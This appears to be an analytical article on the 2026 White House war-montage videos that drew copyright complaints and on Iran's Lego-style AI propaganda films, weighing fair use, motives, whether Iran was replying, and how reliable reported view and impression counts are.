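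The *Yu-Gi-Oh!* franchise, whose characters appear in the Justice video, denied any involvement through an official account. Other companies have objected to different posts. IndyCar, the motor-racing series, told the government in August 2025 that it would prefer its property not to appear in publicity for an immigration detention centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House’s bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics* (2026). In September 2026 the company behind *Tetris* criticised a "Build the Wall" game on the White House website and said it took copyright infringement "very seriously". The game disappeared about a week after its launch, according to Jeyaretnam (2026), in *White House Removes ‘Build the Wall’ Game After Tetris Rebuke*.

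No one with the power to license the clips is known to have given permission for the Justice video. Stiller and Downes said they had not, O'Donnell approved only afterwards, and the White House would not tell the Associated Press whether it would accommodate people who complained. A studio could have agreed privately, but the White House would have had good reason to mention that when facing these complaints.

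The White House kept using other people's work after the complaints. In July it put Katy Perry's "Firework" over footage of strikes on Iran, and Perry said she was "deeply appalled" (Turner-Williams, *Katy Perry Condemns White House for Using Her Music*). In November it posted a picture modelled on a *Legend of Zelda* game (VGC, *White House uses Zelda imagery in political post*, 2026), although the Pokémon Company had condemned an earlier use of its characters.

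### Why the *Call of Duty* video disappeared

The *Call of Duty* video is the only prominent post of the March series that came down, sometime between about 7 and 19 March. The Week's *Why is Trump gamifying the war in Iran?* reports that it had 58 million views in three days, so it was still up on about 7 March. On 19 March, Landers reported that it had "eventually" come down after more than 50 million views.

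Neither the White House nor Activision, which publishes the game, appears to have explained it. The Daily Beast had asked for comment from Activision and from representatives of Childish Gambino, whose song "Bonfire" plays throughout. Either Activision or the song's owners could have sent X a copyright notice. In 2013 Activision made a copyright complaint about a North Korean propaganda film that used *Call of Duty* scenes of a burning city, and YouTube removed the film, according to PCR's *North Korean propaganda removed for use of copyrighted Call of Duty footage* (2013).

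Platforms have acted against Trump too. In 2019 Twitter and YouTube blocked an altered Nickelback music video he had shared, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. But when X disables a video for copyright reasons, it usually leaves a notice in its place, and Landers mentions none, so it is a little more likely that the White House deleted the post, perhaps after a private request. It had already quietly deleted an immigration video set to Sabrina Carpenter's "Juno" after she objected, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Quietly Deletes ICE Video That Featured Sabrina Carpenter's Song 'Juno'*.

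### Who owns a clip

Most of the people who complained about the Justice video could not have sent a copyright notice. Copyright belongs to whoever created a work or acquired the rights to it, and appearing in a film does not make an actor an owner. Actors, directors and writers normally sign their contributions over to the studio. A game company likewise owns the lines a voice actor records for it. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court held that an actress had no copyright in her five-second performance, even though the film-maker had tricked her into appearing in an anti-Islamic film.

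Stiller directed the film, but the man dancing in the clip is Tom Cruise, and the studio would ordinarily decide whether to complain. Performers may have other claims under state laws that protect a person's likeness or federal law against false endorsement. But those laws deal mainly with advertising, and the White House was not selling a product.

Music is more complicated because a song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. TikTok's agreements with record companies let ordinary users add songs from its library. Record companies argue that these agreements do not cover institutions promoting themselves, and they have sued the biscuit chain Crumbl and the shoe retailer DSW over songs in promotional posts. TikTok can also mute a song without removing the video, which is why Kesha's and Swift's music disappeared while the videos stayed up.

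### Whether the Justice video was fair use

Copying without permission is legal if it counts as fair use. Fair use is a rule of federal law, although Blaze Media described it as something that platforms allow when the person posting makes no money from it. *Fair Use Week 2021* (Enimil, 2021) lists the four factors a court considers under section 107 of the Copyright Act, none of which decides the case alone: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the harm to the original's market.

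A fair use dispute would mostly be about purpose. The White House could say that it used scenes made for entertainment to make a political argument, without charging anyone. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, thought this defense might work for the football video. "Once you're making an argument, no matter how offensive an argument it is," she told The Washington Post, courts are much more willing to find fair use. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ex-NFL players don't want Trump using them to sell the Iran war* (2026) summarises her comments, and EssentiallySports gives her version of the government's argument: "Sports and killing people are fun things that Americans are good at."

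The main obstacle to a fair use defense is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. *Putting the “Use” Back in Fair Use* (Englund, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Court ruled for Goldsmith on the question of purpose. Giving a picture a new meaning was not enough when both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. Someone who borrows a work without commenting on it needs another good reason to borrow that particular work. The Justice video does not comment on *Breaking Bad*. It uses Walter White because viewers know him and the line sounds threatening. But the foundation was selling to the same kind of customer as Goldsmith, while the White House was not competing with anyone who makes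 television dramas.

Other cases give the White House mixed support. On 30 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled on Netflix's documentary series *Tiger King*, which included 66 seconds of somebody else's film of a funeral. Tushnet was one of the scholars who filed a brief in the case. The judges reversed their own earlier ruling and found the use transformative enough to be fair, according to a *Variety* report that Currier (2026) quotes. But Netflix had used the clip to explain real events, which the White House could hardly claim for Superman. In an older case about footage of the 11 September attacks, summarised by the law firm Finnegan, the court thought a jury could accept that making a political argument was a sufficiently different purpose. That case is closer to the Justice video, but the ruling came before the Warhol decision.

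A federal court in New York rejected a fair-use defence from Townsquare, a company that had published another person's video of a fight with only a few sentences of commentary, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *We Still Don’t Know the Second Circuit’s Position on Embedding*. Unlike Townsquare, the White House is not a business, and the Justice video changes its material far more, by cutting it into fragments and setting them against footage of real strikes. Smith, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that courts seem to adjust the usual tests without admitting it when the use is political, which would probably also help the government.

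The nature of the originals favours the studios, because the law protects invented stories more strongly than factual records. The amount taken favours the White House for nearly every film. Two or three seconds of *Gladiator*, for example, is a tiny part of the film. But a court may also ask whether the White House took the most valuable part of a work, and "I am the danger" is one of the best-known lines in its series. The White House's position on amount is weaker for the music, because a remix of "Techno Syndrome" plays under the video and may use up to 42 seconds of a track that lasts only a few minutes.

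Seeing a moment of *Top Gun: Maverick* on X won't stop anyone from watching the film, and the embarrassment of appearing in a war video doesn't count as market harm. But owners sell licences for clips and songs, and losing those fees can count. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Copyright’s Big Year* (2026) observes that since the Warhol decision courts have begun to consider purpose and market harm together, so a use that replaces a normal licence may count against the user on both.

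The film clips have a reasonable chance of being fair use, but the music is much less likely to qualify. The football video is less likely to be fair use than the Justice video because it consists almost entirely of one league's highlights, which the league makes money from licensing. The *Call of Duty* video used a longer stretch of a single game and added a recognisable song.

### Suing the federal government

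A copyright owner who wanted to challenge the White House's use of their work in court would have to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington within three years of the infringement. The owner could not sue the employee who edited the video. The federal government can be sued only with its consent, which it has given for copyright claims in 28 U.S.C. 1498(b). The court can award money but cannot order the White House to take anything down.

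Suing can also be very slow. Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024) describes a company that sued over patents and copyright in March 2016. In May 2024, the court was still deciding whether the case should go to trial.

No copyright owner appears to have filed a claim over the Justice video or its companions, though the deadline for the March videos is not until March 2029. A studio that sued would likely win only a licence fee for three seconds of film, after years of litigation against an administration whose cooperation it may need on other matters. A notice to the platform is cheaper and can get the video removed within hours, whereas the Court of Federal Claims cannot order its removal.

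### How far to believe the officials about motive

Cheung had a reason to tell Kesha that her complaint was useful to him, whether or not it was, because saying so might discourage other singers from complaining. His remark could describe a plan or be an attempt to make the best of bad publicity. The Swift captions suggest that there was a plan at least some of the time. There is no such evidence for the Justice video, since its caption did not tag or tease anyone and Cheung made his remark three days before the White House posted it. The removal of the *Call of Duty* video also fits poorly with his account, because a White House that welcomed outrage would have had reason to keep the video up, unless a copyright owner forced it to take the video down.

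The anonymous officials are slightly more believable when they admit to "an entertainment factor", which Kelly's prepared line left out when it presented the videos as a record of military success. But they were also boasting to a reporter about their own work, and people who boast about numbers tend to remember the numbers as having been their goal.

Roger Stahl told Landers that the administration would rather have people discuss its strange videos than fuel prices, shipping or dead soldiers. That is plausible, and a White House denial would be weak evidence against it, because the administration would never admit such a motive in a statement. Still, Stahl inferred this motive from who stood to benefit, and the videos would have distracted people even if their makers had only wanted to amuse their friends.

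The people involved may also have had different motives. Leavitt may have cared about impressions and Wales about pride, while whoever chose Walter White may have just liked the line. None of the officials explained who edited the Justice video, who approved it or why it contains those clips. The editors' drafts and messages would be much better evidence than a press statement, but none have become public.

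## Whether Iran's videos answered the White House, and how the two differ

By mid-April 2026, reporters were calling the two sides' posts a "meme war", and some wrote that the White House had started it and Iran had answered. Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* (2026), relaying France 24, said an Iranian cartoon with Trump as a Lego figure "appears to be a direct response" to the White House's online strategy. The Express Tribune's *Iran deploys AI satire to mock Trump, Netanyahu* stated as fact that the Lego videos were a response to the gamification of the war.

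Other writers think Iran was responding to the bombing. Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz, two philosophers who write about AI propaganda, took that view in The Guardian. bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* (2026) dates the "opening salvo" of the Iranian campaign to shortly after the strikes of 28 February, and Alpert (2026), in *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, links the memes to the bombing of the Minab school. Even France 24 described the White House posts as a whole and did not single out the Justice video. The narrower claim that this one video shaped what Iranians made needs its own evidence.

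### Lego before the war

Iranian state television was using Lego-style animation to depict war months before March 2026. On 24 June 2025, eleven days after fighting broke out between Israel and Iran, its Channel 3 broadcast an animated film in this style. The Jewish Press (2025) describes a horned devil sitting at a table with caricatures of Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, as they use a map to plan a strike on a military complex in Isfahan. Crowds then fill Iran's streets, and Iranian missiles hit Israeli towers, ports and air bases while small Jewish figures run for the shelters. The film uses music from *Tehran*, an Israeli spy series, and ends with the line "We are the ones who control the game" in four languages.

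Iranian broadcasters had turned Trump into a toy and joked about war as a game eight months before the Justice video, and nearly three months before Homeland Security set footage of its arrests to the *Pokémon* song. Trump, Netanyahu and the devil appeared together again in one of the best-known Lego films of March 2026. Propagandists for other governments had also used Lego imagery. 404 Media mentions *Once Upon a Virus*, a Chinese short from 2020 that mocked the American response to Covid, and pictures of fake Lego sets showing soldiers' funerals, which Russian propagandists circulated before an election in Moldova.

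Explosive Media, the Iranian group behind many of this year's Lego videos, started with one-minute videos of presenters talking about the war in Farsi. These had no Lego in them, and few people watched them. *Explosive Media*, a study by RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information operations, dates the group's first posts on Telegram and Instagram to 25 June 2025, the day after the Channel 3 broadcast. The group's Persian name means "explosive news".

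### The first two weeks of the war

The earliest pro-Iranian material of the 2026 war was presented as news. On 1 March the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted an AI-generated picture of wreckage at the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. Iran had hit the headquarters the day before, but BBC Verify and The Guardian found that the picture exaggerated the damage. Old videos of explosions in Ukraine and China also circulated as footage of Iranian hits on Israel.

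Much of this probably had nothing to do with the Iranian government. According to X's head of product, one man in Pakistan had hacked 31 accounts, renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on the day before the war, and used them to post AI war videos. BBC Verify reported that many creators were simply after money. On 3 March X said it would suspend payments for 90 days to any account that posted unlabelled AI images of armed conflict.

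Pro-Iranian accounts were using AI in this war before the White House posted its first montage, and the White House's montages used little or no AI. 404 Media's claim that Iran "did not start the AI-generated propaganda war" may be fair if the start was Trump's AI posts of 2025, but it does not fit the first week of March 2026.

RRM Canada found that Explosive Media switched from Farsi presenters to English-language AI videos with Lego-style figures on 7 March, two days after the Justice video. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced one of the earliest of these videos to the group's Telegram account. The video shows a Lego Trump waking in a cold sweat while Iran attacks American warships. Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reposted it within an hour.

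The gap of only two days between the videos is the first argument for a direct reply. The Justice video appeared on Friday morning, Tehran time. *Legos at War* (Cline, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Explosive Media as saying that the team can make a two-minute video in about 24 hours of full-time work. At that speed, someone could have watched the Justice video that morning and posted an answer on Saturday.

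But the timetable is tight for beginners. Explosive Media gave the figure after it had become known for these films, and before 7 March it had published videos of people talking to a camera. It would have needed to choose a new look, learn to keep the characters consistent from shot to shot, and write for an audience in another language. A group starting from nothing on Friday morning might have managed that by Saturday night, but it seems more likely that the work was already under way. If the White House prompted it, the *Call of Duty* video of 4 March is a better candidate than the Justice video. The killing of Khamenei on 28 February is a better candidate than either, since it left a full week to make the film.

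The other famous Lego film of those days, which features Trump, Netanyahu and the devil, came from the Iranian state. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Tasnim shared it on Tuesday 10 March and that its watermark belonged to the Revayat-e Fath institute, a state-run producer. Many later accounts mistakenly credit it to Explosive Media. The Strategist's *What to learn from Iran's outperformance in its meme war* (2026) notes that people also make the opposite mistake, crediting Explosive Media's videos to Revayat-e Fath, which the article links to the Revolutionary Guard.

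Nobody seems to have established when the state film first aired. AFP's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* (2026), also from 10 March, says only that the institute released it on state television after the attacks of 28 February. If it first aired before the evening of 5 March, it cannot have been an answer to the Justice video.

State media soon put out another video. NDTV's *Iran Mocks Trump, Netanyahu In Lego Video After Mojataba Khamenei's Appointment* describes a Lego-style account of national mourning and the clerics' 8 March vote for Khamenei's son, with Trump and Netanyahu looking distressed at the news. These films quickly turned events from the war itself into subjects.

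On 12 March the Iranian embassy in The Hague posted a parody of *Inside Out*, the Pixar film set inside a child's head. In the parody the head is Trump's, and demons in it demand that he lie to the press. The text of the post refers to the dead children of Minab. Trump had told reporters on 7 March that Iran hit the school there, but on 11 March The New York Times reported that a military investigation had found an American Tomahawk missile responsible. The embassy was almost certainly answering Trump's denial, and it is a coincidence that the White House had used a lizard from another Pixar film a few days earlier.

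### What the embassies were answering

Before the war, Iran's embassies posted routine news, such as the arrival of trade delegations. *How Iran is gaining ground in the information war*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that missions in Ghana, Zimbabwe and a handful of other places started to mock Trump when the conflict began.

Many of these posts are plainly replies, because they refer to what they are answering. When Trump talked of "joint control" of the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted a car dashboard with two steering wheels. After he threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation, another post showed a blank-faced dog with a caption about people who had waited up to see it happen. Both examples come from the NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, by the researcher Sima Aghazadeh. The embassy in Thailand showed Trump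 threatening to "covfefe" unless the strait opened, a reference to a garbled tweet from his first term.

The clearest case of a direct reply came in April, after Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself in robes at a sick man's bedside, with light coming from his hands. RTÉ News' *Slopaganda - how Iran's viral videos skewer the US* reports that Christians among his own supporters objected, and that Trump said the picture showed him as a doctor. Cline describes a video from Iran's embassy in Tajikistan that opens with Trump's picture and ends with Jesus punching him into a fiery pit.

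Some American officials answered Iranian posts as well, though only with criticism. In a statement in To Vima, the White House said the Iranian material "clearly has no basis in reality". According to 404 Media, Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, wrote on X that the ideology of a video shared by RT was "resentment-driven". The video shows victims of American wars looking up at the sky. Cline cites reports that American embassies in Bahrain, Indonesia and Azerbaijan sent cables urging Washington to do more against the Iranian campaign.

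### Bans, copies and later posts

YouTube and Instagram both acted against Explosive Media in April, though sources differ on when and why YouTube did so. On 7 April Politico reported that the group's "original" YouTube channel had been removed. The National (2026) found no YouTube account on 10 April, and Cline dates the removal to 12 April. The group may have had more than one channel. It said YouTube had objected to "violent content" and asked whether Lego-style animations were really violent, but Cline quotes YouTube as citing a breach of its rules on "spam, deceptive practices and scams". Instagram blocked the group for several hours on 9 April.

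Cline suspects that "quiet American government 'encouragement'" led to the YouTube ban but gives no evidence. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the ban was meant to suppress "the truth" about the war. At the time, his government was keeping most Iranians off the internet. The Irish Times' *Iran has unleashed Gen Z tech warriors to ridicule the Trump administration* (2026) reported that the blackout had lasted more than four weeks by mid-April and called it the longest any government had imposed.

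The videos stayed up on X and Instagram after the bans, and RRM Canada lists accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky, Spotify and SoundCloud. Iranian diplomats also shared them. The EurAsian Times' *Iran stuns U.S. in propaganda war* reports that on 22 April, well after YouTube had closed the channel, Iran's embassy in South Korea shared a Lego-themed video about the bombing of the girls' school and of Iranian hospitals. A platform may well be slower to act against an embassy's account than an anonymous studio's.

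By then other people were making their own videos. The Iranian accounts PersiaBoi and Southern Punk produced Lego-style ones. Nukta, a Pakistani outlet, made one before the talks in Islamabad on 11 April, and "No Kings" protesters in the United States borrowed the anti-Trump imagery for their demonstrations. China's state broadcaster CCTV used animals instead, in an AI-generated fable called "The White Eagle and Persian Cat", which msuiche describes in *From La Fontaine to Lego characters as ideological delivery systems*.

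The makers of the Lego copies reused the toy figures, so the source is obvious. Nobody has pointed to a comparable Iranian copy of the Justice video, with film heroes intercut with real strikes. Aghazadeh lists "remixed battle footage" among what Iran-linked accounts posted, which sounds closer to the White House's method, but he gives no dates or examples.

The White House did not take up the Iranian form either. Its Katy Perry video in July still paired real explosions with someone else's pop song. The Iranian Lego films continued at least into the summer. The EurAsian Times describes one in which hundreds of Iranian soldiers ambush an American rescue team in the mountains, over a rap about a mission that "looked like retreat". The film refers to the rescue of an American airman. US officials told the BBC that he was alive and receiving treatment in Kuwait.

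### Who runs Explosive Media

Whether the group was answering the White House depends partly on who decided what it made. Its members described themselves to the Associated Press as "just a group of friends working voluntarily", with their own laptops and no funding (McNeil, 2026, *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*). They told The New Yorker that they were a "student-led media team".

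That account weakened in April, when a representative who calls himself Mr Explosive spoke to the BBC in silhouette. The Jerusalem Post reported that he first denied working for the Iranian government, then called it a "customer" when questioned. The BBC reported that officials had commissioned several projects directly from the group. He said that his team had fewer than ten people and that it was "honorable to work for the homeland".

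A customer does not necessarily buy everything a studio makes, so the admission does not settle who paid for any particular Lego film. In McNeil's report, Mahsa Alimardani, a director at the human rights group WITNESS, argues more broadly that Iran had restricted the internet so severely that anyone with the bandwidth to generate and upload such videos must be "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". To Vima likewise says that only selected pro-government people and companies kept their access. This is good evidence that the government permitted the videos but weaker evidence that it directed them, because a government can give a friendly studio internet access without deciding what it makes.

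RRM Canada tried to identify the patron through a presenter who appears in more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos, going back to June 2025. He strongly resembles a man whom the group's Instagram account credited as a collaborator on a Lego-style video of 17 March, a credit that Instagram requires the collaborator to approve. The collaborator had worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, a hardline politician who lost the 2024 presidential election and represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025, a post on a Telegram account belonging to Jalili directed subscribers to follow the collaborator at Explosive Media.

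The unit concludes from this that the group is "likely linked" to Jalili. The link depends on a resemblance between two faces, though the Telegram post strongly supports it. This evidence ties one member to one politician's staff, which is weaker than the summary's claim to have "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state. Still, young men from a hardline politician's media team, working with official access and some official commissions, are very different from a group of friends with laptops.

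Explosive Media has talked freely about its reasons, but it has not credited the White House in any of its widely quoted answers. Mr Explosive told the BBC that the team chose Lego "because it is a world language". He said he kept using the Epstein files, the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, to show audiences what kind of confrontation they were watching. The group complained to the Associated Press about decades of Western control of the media and said, "This time, we're doing it better."

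"Better" implies a comparison with Western media in general, not with the White House in particular. The silence isn't conclusive either, because a propagandist has little to gain from admitting that the enemy gave him the idea. However, a group that enjoys taunting Trump might equally have enjoyed saying that he started it.

### Reply, shared habit or state programme

There are three possible explanations, and they overlap. The Iranian makers may have been replying to the White House. Both sides may have separately drawn on a style of online humor that each already used. Or the Lego videos may have come from the Iranian state's long effort to reach foreigners, which the war made visible.

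The case that Iran's videos were a reply rests on the dates. Explosive Media changed its language and style two days after the Justice video and three days after the *Call of Duty* one. The order in which journalists told the story may also have swayed them. Michigan Public (2026) lists the White House's clips first, then introduces the Lego films with "meanwhile". The New World's *Bricks and Slaughter*, an article about an Iranian Lego film, opens with the White House's reel of *Top Gun*, *Braveheart* and *Transformers*. Neither opening states that the White House's videos prompted the Iranian ones, but a reader who meets them in that order will easily infer it.

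The apparent lack of any reference to the White House video in the early Lego films is evidence that they were not answering it. The embassies' posts show that when Iranian officials want to answer something, they quote, caption and deface it. Published descriptions of the early Lego films mention no Superman, Walter White, "flawless victory" or play on "justice the American way", although the caption's omission of "truth" was an obvious opening for a joke. The films respond to the school, Epstein, Netanyahu and the warships.

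Iranian and American references can match without one side borrowing from the other, because both draw on well-known American popular culture. According to 404 Media, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, the cleric Shahab Moradi asked on Iranian television whom Iran could possibly kill in return. "Are we supposed to take out Spider-Man and SpongeBob?" he said, because all of America's heroes were cartoon characters. Six years later the White House used SpongeBob to celebrate strikes on Iran. Its staff were almost certainly not answering Moradi, since SpongeBob is one of the first things people think of when they think of American popular culture.

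Emma Briant, an expert on information warfare at the University of Notre Dame, told RTÉ News that AI also makes such convergence easier. Generators trained on Western material are "fine-tuned for Western humour and cultural references", so a small team in Tehran can make an American-looking cartoon without studying American government posts. This explains the videos' polish, but not why a group that had been on Instagram since June 2025 waited until March 2026 to make them.

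Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, offers the best explanation of that delay. In To Vima's report, Bajoghli says that Iran's leaders had realised their solemn, martyr-filled messages were not catching on abroad, and that the Revolutionary Guard began investing in media production companies about ten years ago to reach a younger and more global audience. Older officials resisted, but the first strikes killed many of that generation, and "the green light has been fully given" to younger people. If this is right, the change should have come soon after 28 February whatever the White House posted, and it did, both in the embassies and at Explosive Media.

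The Strategist also says that Iran had been testing sarcastic and humorous formats for years, and the Channel 3 film of 2025 supports this. But years of testing don't necessarily mean that Iran had a plan for March. Cline doubts that the makers had an overarching plan and thinks they may have been choosing targets as they came up. Nobody outside Iran can tell whether the embassies received common themes from the foreign ministry or the Revolutionary Guard, or were competing to post the best joke.

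A few dates would help separate these explanations. The broadcast log for the Revayat-e Fath film would show whether it came before the Justice video. The embassies' posts from 28 February to 2 March would show whether they had turned to mockery before the White House's first montage on 3 March. Explosive Media's Telegram channel, where presenters were commenting on the war in Farsi that week, may be even more useful. If one of them talked about the *Call of Duty* or Justice video on 5 or 6 March, a reply would be much more plausible. Dated project files from the first Lego film would be the best evidence, but the group is unlikely to release them.

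For now it seems unlikely that the Justice video caused the Lego films. State television already had the format, the war supplied the subject and the anger, and the deaths of older officials probably removed an obstacle to making them. The White House's montages may have hurried Explosive Media's move into English by showing that people abroad would watch a war as entertainment. They certainly affected how others saw the Lego films. Reporters who had just written about SpongeBob could easily present a toy Trump as the other side of a "meme war", which made a better story than one side alone.

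### The Revayat-e Fath film beside the Justice video

The state's film runs for about two minutes and has no dialogue. In AFP's description, Trump sits between Netanyahu and the devil, looking at an album labelled "Epstein file". Enraged, he hits a red button. A missile goes up through the clouds and comes down on a classroom, where girls in pink headscarves are listening to a smiling teacher. The teacher writes "My homeland is my life" on the board, and the screen goes dark.

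In the next scene, a pink backpack and a pair of pink shoes lie in rubble. An Iranian officer picks up the bag and weeps, then becomes enraged. The Revolutionary Guard then attacks Israel and American interests around the region as nationalist music plays. The film ends with a dedication to the pupils killed in the strike.

The Iranian video's plot gives the war a cause, a crime and a punishment. The Justice video has hardly any plot, and its clips could run in almost any order. Marc Owen Jones, a professor at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Al Jazeera that Explosive Media's videos had a real story and carefully planned details, while the American side mostly relied on Hollywood clips. The Strategist calls the American output "a highlights reel".

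Because the film tells a story, it can also mislead in ways that a reel can't. It presents distracting people from Epstein as Trump's whole reason for going to war, and there is no good evidence for that. A smaller error is the classroom full of girls, since most of the pupils killed at Minab were boys. The film's central event did happen, though, whereas the Justice video makes almost no checkable claims.

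The two films also treat the enemy differently. The villains in the Iranian one are two named politicians. Ordinary Americans do not appear as targets, so an American viewer can side with the schoolchildren against the president. The Justice video has no Iranian characters.

Most analysts say the two sides were talking to different audiences. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told RTÉ News that the White House is in effect continuing a domestic political campaign, while Iran is fighting "a global war" because it can't win the military one. AFP thinks the lack of dialogue suggests a film designed for viewers abroad.

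Kelsey Atherton, chief editor at the Center for International Policy, partly disagrees. Atherton told 404 Media that both sides were after Americans who watch short videos. The makers of Iran's videos want those viewers to turn against the war and want soldiers to quit, as North Vietnam did when it dropped leaflets about inequality at home on black American troops. The White House wants the same viewers to feel that the war is righteous. But Atherton said its posts work like "group-chat in-jokes aimed at keeping cohesion", which narrows their audience. Atherton also said that viewers already had to be steeped in that culture, referring chiefly to the *Wii Sports* video.

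404 Media argues that game memes demand special knowledge while almost anyone recognises Lego. The jokes in the Lego videos are harder to follow, though. According to McNeil, Explosive Media and similar groups have mocked a bruise on Trump's hand, quarrels inside his movement and Hegseth's confirmation hearing. Wired credited Explosive Media with an "in-depth understanding of American culture and media", and viewers need some of that understanding to get the jokes. The Minab film is easier to follow because viewers need no background knowledge to understand its image of a child's shoes in rubble.

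The Justice video is triumphant throughout, while the Minab film moves from menace to grief and then to triumph. Explosive Media's own films are usually closer to the White House's style, with insulting rap and a sweating, frightened Trump. RTÉ News describes one that shows him crowned in the middle of a chessboard while the letters of "loser" rise from the ash.

Many of the Iranian videos are also antisemitic. They portray Netanyahu as a puppet master or show him drinking blood, and Atherton thinks they often present ordinary hawkishness as a "sinister and supernatural evil". The devil at Trump's table in the state's film fits that description. Mr Explosive told the BBC that his videos were "anti-Zionist", not antisemitic, but that is hard to accept when the image is of a Jewish leader drinking blood.

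Videos from both sides make revenge enjoyable. In an Explosive Media film from late March, missiles carry labels such as "For Hiroshima" and "For Flight 655", the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988 with 290 people aboard. Aghazadeh describes retaliation in these films as a sort of bookkeeping that closes an account of Western violence, and points out that the makers omit the Iranian government's torture and killing of its own people and the Ukrainian airliner that Iran itself shot down. The Minab film lingers on the victims of an American missile, but in AFP's description nobody mourns anyone the Iranian missiles hit.

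Aghazadeh thinks Iranians would see the Lego videos very differently from one another. A supporter of the government might be proud of them, a disillusioned young person might find them bitterly funny, and someone who had suffered under the government might see only an attempt to cover up that suffering. With the internet cut off, most Iranians had little chance to watch the videos.

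## What view counts, network studies and polls show

Both governments' videos were widely seen outside Iran. The Justice video had more than 64 million views on X by 19 March, two weeks after the White House posted it, according to Landers. The *Call of Duty* video gathered views faster, reaching 58 million in three days according to The Week, and might well have overtaken the Justice video if it had stayed up.

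The other companion videos with published counts drew fewer views. In the Reuters report that Interaksyon republished on 9 March, the "Macarena" clip had over 18 million views and the SpongeBob clip over 9 million on X and TikTok together. Bangor Daily News (2026) mentions posts in the same style that drew hundreds of thousands of views and likes. Reporters tend to quote the biggest numbers, so the two famous hits make the typical post seem more popular than it was.

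For *Inside the White House's Meme Strategy to Sell the Iran War*, published on 17 March, Wall Street Journal reporters reviewed over 100 videos that the White House had posted on TikTok and X since the war began. Many, but not all, were about Iran, according to Pulse's summary of the review, *How the White House Is Turning the Iran War Into Viral Videos*. At about the same time, NBC counted "roughly a dozen" that mixed the war with games, films or sport, so most of the White House's wartime videos were probably more ordinary than the ones that made the news.

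### Two billion impressions, then three

The White House's totals are far larger. Leavitt claimed 2 billion impressions over "the past few days", and an anonymous official claimed 3 billion over four days to Politico. "That blows away anything we've ever done in the second term," the official added, in the version Newswav carries. Neither specified the days, platforms or videos, and it is unclear whether the 3 billion includes the 2 billion.

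These claims are hard to reconcile with the public counts. The four videos with known figures total about 149 million views, a twentieth of 3 billion, and took more than four days to reach that total. If all 100 or so videos in the Journal's review had contributed equally, each would have needed about 30 million impressions, well above what the "Macarena" clip received in its first six days. The rest may have come from Instagram and Facebook, or from other people's reposts. The official may also have exaggerated. The White House could easily settle the question by releasing a breakdown by post and platform.

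IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* describes the 2 billion figure in a way that Leavitt never did. It opens by stating that "AI-generated content" promoting the war had accumulated more than 2 billion impressions, and its headline credits "new research". Further down, it quotes Leavitt on "the White House videos" and correctly describes the number as the White House's own unaudited count. Leavitt was talking about videos that her colleagues had mostly cut together from existing clips, and nobody had measured AI content.

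The 3 billion figure, if accurate, equals about 11 views for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. That doesn't mean every adult saw the videos eleven times that week.

The 3 billion impressions don't show how many people saw the White House's videos, because one person can account for dozens of impressions. If 60 million people each had the videos on their screens 50 times, the total would also be 3 billion, and more than three-quarters of American adults could have seen none of them. Many of the 60 million might not be American either. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), a study of Chinese propaganda on TikTok, reports that only 37% of Americans used the app in 2025.

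Impressions do not measure approval either. X adds to a post's view count when the post appears on a user's screen, whether the user likes it, dislikes it or scrolls past. Ben Stiller presumably watched the Justice video before he complained about it, and his view counted the same as an admirer's.

Some published measures of reach are even looser. Fox News reported an analysis of posts containing the word "Iran" between 28 February and 7 March, which put their "potential views" at 1.5 trillion. That is about 180 for every person on Earth in eight days. Analysts usually get such figures by adding up the followers of everyone who posted, which assumes that every follower saw every post.

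### What researchers counted on the Iranian side

Four research groups produced most of the figures for pro-Iranian videos, but they studied different things. Graphika focused mainly on where videos came from, and traced one early Lego-style film to Explosive Media. Forbes reported in late March that RT's copy of that film had drawn about 850,000 views on X. This figure helps identify who helped the film spread, but it covers only one film.

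Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting disinformation, tried to measure a whole campaign in *The AI Propaganda War* (2026). It found more than 37,000 pieces of pro-Iranian content on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March. Much of the content was made or altered with AI, and it drew over 145 million views in total. TikTok accounted for 72% of the views and Instagram for 0.2%.

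Cyabra's 145 million figure refers to fake footage of the war, such as missiles hitting the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, an Iranian stealth bomber that does not exist, and men painting decoy aircraft on a runway to fool American pilots. Some later accounts mistakenly attach the figure to the Lego videos, but Explosive Media posted its first English Lego-style film on 7 March, the last day of the study.

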